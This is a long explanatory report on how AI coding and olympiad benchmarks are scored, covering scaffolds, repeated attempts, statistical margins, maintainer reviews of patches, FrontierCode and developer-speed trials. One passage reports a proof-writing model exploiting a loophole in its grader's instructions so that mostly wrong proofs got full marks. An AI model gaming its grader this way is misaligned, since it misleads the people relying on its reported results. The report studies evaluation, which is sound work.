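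The same thing happens in software. Many programs check usernames, and some will contain the same `$` mistake that Django did. A model that learned from Django's fix could repair that mistake in a program it had never seen.

Using a known method on a new problem would be odd to call cheating, and it differs from repeating the answer to a particular question. Students prepare for olympiads by solving old problems, and programmers get better by remembering earlier bugs. Applying what they learned to new cases is a large part of both skills.

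Researchers can measure that difference by writing new questions that closely resemble the old ones. Cruz and Aji describe GSM1k, a set of school mathematics problems designed to match an older public set called GSM8K. Some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on the new problems, although they needed much the same methods. Those models had evidently learned something about the old questions that didn't carry over even to very similar ones. Equal accuracy on both sets would have shown that a model could solve more problems of that kind, but it might still struggle with a problem that needed a new idea.

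## How much of a score belongs to the model, and when is a difference real?

Even on new tasks with sound tests, the same model can get very different scores depending on the scaffold around it, how much computing power the system uses, and luck.

A scaffold can give a model tools, repeated attempts, criticism, revision and selection, and these help some models much more than others. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 50 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of university contest problems written in Lean. Each model worked without tools, then inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where it could run code, and then in the researchers' workflow, which adds rounds of criticism from a separate reviewing agent. The table shows how many problems each model solved. The researchers call these results provisional.

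| Model | No tools | Codex | Full workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 46 | 50 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 4 | 47 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 4 | 13 |

Tools produced nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement but very little of Kimi K3's, which depended on the reviewer. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol scores more than ten times as high as Kimi K3, but in the full workflow their scores are nearly equal. The first column comes closest to testing the model alone, but it mostly measures whether a model can write flawless Lean without checking it, which hardly anyone needs.

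### Repeated attempts

Suppose a system solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails all *k* attempts with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 99.5% chance in 50. If its chance on each attempt is 1%, it has a 39% chance of solving the problem at least once in 50 attempts.

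The formula applies to a single problem, and it can be badly wrong if *p* is an average over many. If a system always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, its average *p* is 50%. For ten attempts the formula then gives 99.9%, but the system would still solve exactly half.

Real models are somewhere in between. Moshkov and colleagues tried this with a version of Nemotron they had trained by reinforcement learning. On 30 practice problems, doubling its first attempts from 128 to 256 per problem raised the number of problems with an accepted proof from 13 to 14. Instead adding 64 attempts from a differently trained version, which took about the same compute, raised it to 15. The best-ranked proofs then earned a total of 159 marks out of 210, compared with 139 after doubling.

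A correct attempt is useful only if the system can identify it. A system that picks one of its 50 attempts at random is no more likely to be right than if it had made a single attempt, with probability *p*. In a programming contest, the judge reports whether a program works, but at the IMO the system has to choose which proof to submit without that feedback.

Suppose a checker passes 20% of correct proofs and 1% of wrong ones. If 10% of a model's proofs of some problem are correct, the share of passed proofs that are correct is

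(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 69%

If only 1% of its proofs are correct, the share falls to 17%. The same checker is therefore much less reliable on hard problems, which need the most attempts.

Brand and Denain recommend looking at single-attempt scores because these are closer to what people get when they use a coding assistant. That seems right for most users, although someone with a good set of tests could run the assistant ten times and keep a version that passes.

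### Criticism and revision

Revising an attempt can help more than starting again. When Moshkov and colleagues used the general version of Nemotron for every step, its accepted proofs were worth 34 points out of 210 after the first round and 145 after eight. Each later round also added 128 attempts, but the small gain from doubling fresh attempts suggests that most of the improvement came from the revisions.

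Yichen Huang and Lin Yang used such a loop in 2025 to reach gold-medal level on that year's IMO problems with publicly available models. In their loop, as Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, one copy of a model wrote a proof, another criticised it, and the first revised it, for around 20 rounds in each of several parallel runs.

The loop did much worse on 30 problems that other researchers had chosen to challenge current systems. For 28 of them, it produced a proof that its own grader gave full marks five times in a row, but most of these proofs were completely wrong. Human experts put its accuracy at 24%. Dang and colleagues found that the writer had exploited a loophole in the grader's instructions. The loop's own grading therefore can't support its gold-medal result, though these failures don't refute that result, which was on different problems.

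Their remedy is to give a doubtful step in a proof to fresh copies of the model, without the surrounding argument. Some copies try to prove the step and others try to disprove it. This method raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on the 30 problems from 23.8% for a single reply to 85.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 15.2% to 66.7%. A model with access to reference solutions did the grading.

Spending more doesn't always lead to a higher score. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the method scored 87.6% at about $9 per problem, while an older DeepSeek system scored 61.9% at an estimated $3,000. Some of that difference is because Gemini is a newer model.

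### Five models in different scaffolds at the 2026 IMO

Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026), in *AutoFyn Technical Report*, ran five models on the 2026 IMO problems in three scaffolds: the provider's web interface, the provider's coding agent, and AutoFyn, which the researchers built.

AutoFyn works in rounds. Each round starts a fresh session of the model with only saved notes and files, so a long record of earlier attempts doesn't clutter its input. One agent assigns others to plan, write and review proofs. The system also searches small cases for counterexamples and checks algebra with software. These checks can expose a false step but can't show that a proof is correct.

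| Model | Provider's coding agent | AutoFyn | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 42.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0 | 34.7 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 29.7 | 6.3 |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.7 | 32.0 | 11.3 |

The scores for the three weaker models are averages over three runs. Under the 2026 medal cutoffs, GLM 5.2 went from bronze to gold, and the two weaker Claude models went from silver to gold. GLM 5.2 scored lowest when the models ran in their providers' agents, but it beat Sonnet 5 when both ran in AutoFyn.

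None of the three weaker models solved Problem 3 in any of their 18 runs in the two agent scaffolds, so the most they could score was 35. AutoFyn brought Opus 4.8 close to that limit. Hasan and colleagues conclude that the model limits what a scaffold can add. That is probably true at this level of effort, but if each run had a 10% chance of solving Problem 3, all 18 would fail about 15% of the time. In that case, many more attempts and a reliable checker might be enough to solve it.

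Most of the researchers work for SignalPilot Labs, and the company's own scaffold came out ahead, so the grading matters. A leading model other than the one that wrote the proof audited each run, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. The grading took place after the runs had ended, so it couldn't guide the systems. But the model's proposed marks may have influenced the medallists, and the technical report doesn't say whether the graders knew which scaffold had produced each proof.

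The grading rule may also have increased AutoFyn's advantage. A proof earned 7 points if complete and 0 if any essential step was missing. An IMO coordinator might give 5 points to a proof with one gap, so closing the gap would add two points at the IMO but seven under this rule. That favours a scaffold that keeps repairing proofs. But the strict rule left little room for the generous partial credit that model graders gave NVIDIA's proofs. The researchers published every graded proof, so others can regrade them.

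GPT-5.6 Sol's gain of two points is too small to mean much. Under this rule, a total of 40 probably means that its proofs had minor faults, not that it failed a problem. Ospanov and colleagues found that even experts often give such proofs different marks. GLM 5.2's gain of 11.3 points is harder to explain by grading alone, but the scaffolds differed in running time, tools and access to reference material, and Hasan and colleagues say they didn't isolate the cause.

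Zhang and colleagues avoided most of the grading problem on the IMO by requiring proofs in Lean. In their system, one agent writes a proof and a separate reviewer looks for faults without seeing the writer's reasoning. The system accepts the proof only if both the reviewer and Lean's checker pass it. It can also reuse smaller results from proofs it has completed.

They compared this workflow with Codex, which they had instructed to keep working towards a goal. On the 2026 IMO, Kimi K3 went from four problems to six and GLM-5.3 from two to four. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved four in both, and GPT-5.6 Sol all six. The researchers also replayed the 2026 IOI:

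| Model | Codex, out of 600 | Full workflow, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 562 | 600 |
| Kimi K3 | 400 | 600 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 347 | 411 |
| GLM-5.3 | 249 | 428 |

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their workflow used more computing power and that they didn't give the two set-ups equal budgets. But more time alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap. On 100 harder tasks in Lean, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex solved 34 and made no further progress after about 30 hours, while the workflow continued to find proofs and solved 63 over 150 hours.

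### Coding scores in a standard scaffold

Coding scores vary with the scaffold too. The next table compares the developers' own figures for SWE-bench Pro with runs by CAIS.

| Model | Developer's figure | CAIS, in Codex | CAIS, standard scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 50.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 52.1% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | – | 56.7% |
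| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | – | 51.4% |

OpenAI's smallest model was less than three points behind its largest in Codex, but 13 points behind in the standard scaffold. OpenAI may have trained these models to use Codex's tools, and the small ones may adapt less easily to other tools. The two Claude models' scores in the standard scaffold were about the same as Anthropic's own figures, or higher.

Vals AI, a firm that tests models, found the opposite for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On its SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in a minimal scaffold and 76.4% in Codex. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in the minimal scaffold and 85.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. But the minimal scaffold took about four times as long per task and cost two to three times as much, so some of its advantage may come from extra test-time compute.

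Developers' figures don't always exceed independent ones. Vals AI reported 88.6% for Opus 4.8 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, the same figures R&D World took from developers' documents. If Vals AI and the developers ran the tests separately, the match to the decimal was partly luck.

The gaps could be much larger in 2025. Brand and Denain got 33% on Verified with DeepSeek R1-0528, while its developer reported 57.6% in another scaffold. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. On another benchmark, MiniMax reported a 23-point difference depending on which software interface testers used to reach its model.

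According to Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified page, in February 2026 it replaced its scaffold, changed the environment in which the tasks run and revised the limits on how much text a model could read and write. When it re-ran key models, their scores improved "significantly", although the models hadn't changed. Epoch AI's main chart now leaves out the older runs. Combining them with the new runs would have made the change in setup look like progress in the models. Because Epoch AI made all the changes at once, the scaffold's contribution can't be worked out from the new scores.

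In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) welcomed the new results SWE-bench's maintainers published that month because AI companies hadn't produced them.

### How much could be luck?

Even with a fixed model and scaffold, a score depends partly on which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. Suppose a system has probability *p* of solving a task drawn at random from some large collection. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The average result is *p*, and the variance (the average squared distance from *p*) is

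p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

For *n* independent tasks the variances add up, so the number of successes has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the number by *n* to get a score divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and *p*:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of the time, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. A score of 80% on 500 tasks therefore has a margin of about ±3.5 points. A score of 70% on DeepSWE's 113 tasks has a margin of about ±8.4 points.

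These margins are for what NIST calls generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider set of similar tasks. They are probably too narrow for SWE-bench Verified, because nearly half its tasks come from Django and a system that does well on one Django task is likely to do well on others.

Running a benchmark several times reduces the effect of luck on the average score, but it doesn't add new tasks. On one *MathArena* leaderboard, GPT-5 has a score of 91.67% with a margin of ±4.9, and its rank could be anywhere from 1st to 17th. The formula gives that margin for 120 answers, presumably from four attempts at each of 30 problems. If GPT-5 always got the same problems right, four attempts would give no more information than one, and the margin would be ±9.9.

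Small changes in a test can also seem to matter when they don't. Epoch AI gave one model the same 198 science questions with different prompts and settings, and its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences weren't statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the settings stayed the same.

### Comparing systems task by task

Comparing two systems on the same tasks is usually more precise than comparing their totals. Some tasks are hard for everyone, and if both systems fail one, it doesn't help to show which is better. Only the tasks on which they differ do. If the first system alone solves *b* of the *n* tasks and the second alone solves *c*, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

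√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

On Vals AI's leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified and Fable 5 scored 95.0%, so they failed 15 and 25 of the 500 tasks. If Fable also failed all 15 tasks that Opus failed, then Opus solved 10 tasks that Fable didn't, Fable solved none that Opus didn't, and the lead is 2.0 ± 1.2 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. If they failed entirely different tasks, then Opus solved 25 that Fable didn't, Fable solved 15 that Opus didn't, and the lead is 2.0 ± 2.5 points, which could easily be due to chance. The totals are the same in both cases, but strong systems probably share many of their failures, so the first case is likely closer to the truth.

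Luu's *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* makes this kind of comparison for DeepSWE, where GPT-5.5 scored 67% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54%. If we treat the scores as coming from separate sets of 113 tasks, the 13-point lead has a margin of error of nearly 13 points, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. Task by task, GPT-5.5 did better on 57, Opus did better on 22, and they tied on 34. If each model were equally likely to win a task on which they differed, a split at least this uneven would happen only about once in 10,000 times, so the lead on this kind of task is almost certainly real.

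Luu still considers the result useless for choosing a coding assistant for his own work, because so few of the tasks resemble it. Of the 79 tasks that separated the models, only four used Rust, a language he often uses coding assistants for, and only one of those was vaguely like anything he had done in the past year.

Using a language model as a grader adds more randomness to scores. Luu also examined Senior SWE-Bench, where a language model helps judge whether a patch is well written. He had the same model grade the same patches ten more times, and its verdict differed from the official one 23% of the time. He considers the difference between scores of 25.0% and 24.4% on that benchmark practically meaningless.

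### What six problems can show

If we treat the six problems on an olympiad paper as a random sample, a perfect score is compatible with a system that solves only 54% of such problems. Solving five of the six is compatible with anything from 36% to nearly 100%. (These are 95% intervals from an exact calculation, because the formula above works badly for so few problems.)

Six problems are also very few for ranking two systems. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) compared eleven models on the 2025 USAMO, with four attempts per problem, using a paired permutation test. Such a test swaps the two models' marks on randomly chosen problems and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the actual gap. If all the marks for a problem are swapped together, six problems allow only 2⁶ = 64 arrangements. Even if one model beats the other on all six, two of the 64 arrangements, or about 3%, give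 a gap that large. If they tie on one problem, the figure rises to about 6%, above the usual 5% threshold.

At the 2026 IMO, Xiaohongshu's system scored 42 points and NVIDIA's scored 30, but their scores differed on only two problems. If two equally good systems differed on two problems, the same system would do better on both half the time. The result is therefore very weak evidence that Xiaohongshu's system would do better than NVIDIA's on the next exam.

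A large enough difference between systems can still show up on the IMO's six problems. In 2025 the best public model that *MathArena* tested scored less than 40%, while the systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five problems. A system with a 40% chance of solving each problem would solve five or six only about 4% of the time, so the Google and OpenAI systems were probably better than the public models, at least with the scaffolds and computing power each had.

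## Would a software project accept the code that passes?

Even a clear lead on SWE-bench shows only that one system's patches pass more tests than another's. In a working project, a maintainer also reads the patch and may reject it because it is hard to follow, ignores the project's conventions or breaks something the tests don't cover. In a study METR published in March 2026, maintainers rejected about three in five of the AI-written patches that had passed the tests, but they also rejected about a third of the human-written fixes that their projects had previously merged.

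### METR's blind review

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and one each from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models. METR's counts by model add up to 265 passing patches, so the other 31 were presumably the failed patches METR used to look for unfair tests.

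METR uploaded the patches to private copies of the projects on GitHub and asked the maintainers to review them as they normally would, either accepting a patch or requesting changes. The maintainers knew that some patches were by people and some by AI, but not which. METR removed stray debugging files and told the maintainers not to mind if a patch lacked new tests, because nobody had asked the models to write any, both of which favoured the models. Maintainers often saw several patches for the same issue, but METR found no sign that they became stricter or more lenient over time.

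The pile also included 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 32 of these, or 68%. METR therefore treats 68% as full marks, and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is

0.34 / 0.68 = 50%

The adjustment makes sense if reviewers accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones. If they also accept 10% of the bad ones, the share *q* of good patches satisfies 0.34 = 0.68q + 0.10(1 − q), which gives about 41%, so the adjustment would overstate the model's performance. It could also understate it, because the human fixes are already in the projects and a maintainer who recognised one may have been readier to accept it. In that case, 68% would be too high a standard.

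Averaged over the five models, the share of tasks passed according to the tests was 24.2 points higher than the adjusted share that maintainers accepted. Without the adjustment the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these two figures imply the following averages:

| Measure | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Patch passed the tests | About 58% |
| Maintainers accepted the patch | About 23% |
| Maintainers accepted the patch, adjusted | About 33% |

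After the adjustment, then, maintainers would reject about 42% of passing patches, which METR describes as roughly half.

METR gives the 24.2 points a standard error of 2.7, but that leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 human fixes, the true acceptance rate for such fixes could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. That would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points, so it is very unlikely to be zero.

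Fussiness over small details doesn't seem to explain the gap either. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to something they would merge. When METR counted every passing patch rated above 80% as a success, a threshold that about 85% of the human fixes met, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

The gap was 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. None of the patches were for Django, which supplies nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

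### What was wrong with the rejected patches

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. From most to least serious, the reasons were that the patch didn't properly fix the problem, that it broke other code, and that its quality was poor, such as long-winded code or a style that didn't match the project's.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests and satisfied maintainers much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that had passed without properly fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4 hardly raised the share of patches that maintainers accepted, though fewer of its patches failed the tests and more failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly by writing better code. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of Anthropic's models.

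METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it succeeds at half the time, measured by how long a person would need.

| Model | Passing patches | Horizon by the tests | Horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
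| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed almost the same number of tasks, so test scores gave little basis for choosing between them, but the maintainers clearly preferred one. The exact horizons are not very reliable because few SWE-bench tasks are very short or very long and METR had to extend its curves beyond the data. METR considers only the large difference between the last two columns reliable.

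The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5, so the data are also compatible with no difference. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap seemed to be narrowing.

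A forum post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, went further, arguing from METR's data that models hadn't improved at programming for over a year. Five models are too few to support that conclusion, particularly when one of the later ones, GPT-5, was unusually weak on quality. The post acknowledges that nobody had measured newer models as carefully.

### Why this isn't a limit on ability

METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. If a maintainer writes "we already have a function for this, please use it", a model may well be able to fix the patch in a minute. METR also thinks better instructions would remove many of the problems with quality and project conventions. All the patches came from one scaffold, which may not have been the best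 one for these models.

The reviews weren't fully realistic either. Projects normally run automatic checks on each pull request, such as tests and formatting checks, but METR couldn't keep these working on old versions of the code. The maintainers were also reviewing fixes for problems their projects had dealt with long before.

The main limitation now is the age of the models tested. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models have scored above 95% on SWE-bench Verified. Code quality improved between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so there is no good reason to assume that the adjusted acceptance rate for passing patches is still 58%. If it were, maintainers would accept these later models' patches on about 55% of the tasks.

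### An earlier study of larger tasks

METR's *Research Update* (2025) had looked at the same question on a smaller scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects also used in METR's trial of how AI affects developers' speed. The projects' own maintainers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The human-written changes averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study.

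The model passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and these had the following faults:

| Fault | Passing patches affected, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Too few tests of its own | 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 3 |
| Formatting or similar errors | 3 |
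| Other poor code quality | 2 |
| Main function missing or wrong | 1 |

The score of zero is much lower than the later result, but it comes from only four patches. Even if half of all passing patches were good enough to merge, a set of four would all fail about 6% of the time. The earlier reviewers also applied a higher standard, because they counted missing tests as a fault, while reviewers in the later study were told not to.

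METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch acceptable, about a third of the time the original work took. The estimate is a rough guess by people who hadn't written the original code. If it is roughly right, a patch that no maintainer would merge can still be a useful start.

### What happens to agents' code in real projects

GitHub projects accepted coding agents' work much more often than the maintainers in METR's reviews did. According to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), projects merged 71.48% of 33,596 pull requests by coding agents. METR's maintainers accepted only about 39% of the patches that had passed tests.

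The conditions on GitHub are easier because people choose which jobs to give an agent, can throw away a bad attempt before anyone else sees it, and can ask for corrections. Many projects are probably also less strict than scikit-learn. The merge rate for GitHub's Copilot was only 43%, but its code was not necessarily worse. A tool that opens pull requests before its user has looked at the code will have a larger share rejected than a tool that waits.

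A pull request can fail for reasons other than bad code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), a study of 8,106 agent-written fixes, found that the causes included timing and workflow problems as well as failing tests and incomplete repairs. For instance, somebody else may have fixed the bug first.

Acceptance doesn't prove that the code was good, either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and compared them with human ones in the same projects. The odds that a merged change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of agents' changes would. When maintainers merged the changes, almost nothing distinguished those that would need fixing from the rest. The same agent wrote about 70% of the later fixes, which gives some support to METR's view that agents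 can improve their work when given another attempt.

### How FrontierCode grades a change

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, is meant to grade code as a project's maintainer would. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each.

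The maintainer lists what a good solution must do and marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is something that would make the maintainer refuse the change. Non-blockers cover lesser matters, such as readability. Various kinds of check then decide whether a solution meets the criteria:

- Hidden tests check what the program does. For open-ended tasks, a language model can adapt the tests to the solution's own function names, which would have prevented the unfair rejections in the pylint task.
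- The system's own tests run on the old, faulty code, where they have to fail. A test that passes there hasn't detected the bug.
- Limits on files and lines catch changes that stray outside the task.
- A language model reads the code and judges its quality.

Before a task goes into the benchmark, its author tries to get a deliberately bad solution past the criteria and checks that they don't reject a sound but unusual one. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, looks for further loopholes. The author then writes four solutions of different quality to see whether their scores spread out sensibly. An experienced developer and then a Cognition researcher review the result, and researchers solve a random selection of the tasks themselves.

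One task asks for a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which a C++ program should use for all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution scored zero.

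The complaint is fair, and no ordinary test would have caught the problem. A reviewer could point it out in one sentence, but FrontierCode, like METR's maintainers, judges the first draft.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blockers and draws on 55% more projects. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. It also puts more weight on "thoroughness", meaning requirements that a system should be able to infer from the request and the existing code. If a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in neighbouring code, a thorough system fixes both.

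This resembles what OpenAI called a fault in SWE-bench Verified, where the tests for the SymPy task covered problems that the task didn't mention. Such a test is unfair unless a good programmer could have worked out what was wanted. In FrontierCode, the maintainer decides this. Maintainers know their project well, but for that reason they may think something is obvious when it isn't.

### What does 49.1% mean?

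The best score reported in November 2026 was 49.1%, for Claude Fable 5.2, in a comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the model's changes. A solution that fails any blocker gets zero. Otherwise its score is

Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion *i*, and cᵢ is 1 if the solution meets it and 0 if not. A solution that clears every blocker but misses non-blockers worth 15% of the weight scores 85%. If that were typical of the solutions that cleared the blockers, 49.1% would mean that about 58% of all solutions did so. The share can't be lower than 49.1%, because no solution scores more than 100%.

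Cognition's own results compare the two latest versions:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Cognition sells coding agents, and SWE-2 is its own model. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the model's 50.0% score as within a point of Claude Fable 5.1's, at a much lower price. Seven weeks later, the company published a harder version of the benchmark on which SWE-2 scored less than half that and fell behind Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon. This suggests that Cognition was not set on flattering its own product. SWE-2 also lost about as many points as Kimi K3, the model Cognition built it from, so there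 is no sign that Cognition had tuned SWE-2 specifically to the older version.

Cognition still stands to benefit if people believe that coding agents have a long way to go and that it knows how to measure their progress. Outsiders can't easily check the benchmark, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination. Lu and colleagues claim an 81% improvement over Pro in grading errors, but in one place the figure covers only wrong solutions that pass, and in another it also covers correct solutions that fail. Epoch AI labels its *FrontierCode 1.1* page "Not enough info", which seems about right for version 2.0 as well.

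Unlike METR's study, FrontierCode tests current models, and it does so on larger changes and in many more projects. Its results suggest that even the best of these models often produce a first draft that a maintainer would send back. But the score can't show whether the gap METR found has shrunk unless Cognition also publishes how often the same solutions pass the hidden tests alone.

There is also no human score to compare with the 49.1%. In METR's study, maintainers rejected 32% of the human fixes, and without that baseline the models would have looked considerably worse than they were. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's audits repeatedly found overlooked cases in the merged code. Some of those human changes would presumably fail the blockers too.

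## Do high coding scores mean that software work gets done faster?

Even a patch that passes every test can slow work down, because somebody has to describe the task, wait for the result, and read it closely enough to understand and trust it. If a maintainer sends a patch back, it can still save time as long as correcting it is quicker than starting from scratch.

Suppose a developer would need time *T* to do a task alone, and needs time *c* to instruct an AI system, wait for it and check its work. The result is usable with probability *p*. If it isn't, the developer does the task by hand. The expected time with AI is

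c + (1 − p)T

AI saves time on average only if *c* < *pT*, where *c* is the overhead of using it, *p* is the chance that its result is good, and *T* is the time the task would take without it. If *p* is 70%, the overhead on an hour-long task has to stay below 42 minutes. For a developer who knows the code well enough to do the task in 15 minutes, it has to stay below 10.5 minutes. A benchmark score is at best an estimate of *p*. Developers can't use it to identify which 30% of the results will be bad, so they have to check all of them.

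The formula slightly understates how much AI helps, since a failed attempt may contain something useful and a developer can do other work while waiting. But it also leaves out the time spent later repairing faults that the developer missed.

### The slowdown of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects, which they had worked on for five years on average. The developers listed real bugs and features they meant to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor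 with AI features, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers estimated

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

and adjusted it for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. The time included any changes that a reviewer asked for. The result was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%, so AI made the work slower. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers' forecasts implied 76 minutes with it. After the trial they believed it had taken about 80, when the true figure was 119. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted about 61 or 62.

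The developers didn't have to use the AI, so being allowed to use it shouldn't have slowed them down if they had judged correctly when it would help. Some may have knowingly worked more slowly because they found that working with AI took less effort. But their estimates after the trial suggest that most didn't notice the delay.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share prompting, waiting and reviewing. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, as the formula predicts, because *T* is small for those tasks.

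By June 2025, a system built on Claude 3.7 had solved 70.2% of SWE-bench Verified. This score is consistent with the trial's result because the tasks differed. The benchmark's reviewers had estimated that about 90% of the Verified tasks would take under an hour, while the trial's tasks took two hours on average. The trial's developers also had to satisfy code reviewers, not just pass tests, in projects averaging more than a million lines of code.

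Becker and colleagues studied sixteen developers, too few to represent the profession, and they say that AI could still speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code. They cite an earlier experiment that found a 56% speed-up, but its participants were writing a very basic web server, and any model's training data contains plenty of examples of that task.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

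In August 2025 METR started a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, using newer tools. It published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). A negative figure in this table means work went faster with AI.

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
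| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. METR also considers the estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

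A trial can miss a gain from AI if developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI makes no difference to seven and halves the time for the other three, so it saves 15% of the total time. If the developer submits only the first seven, the trial finds no effect. One participant did avoid submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

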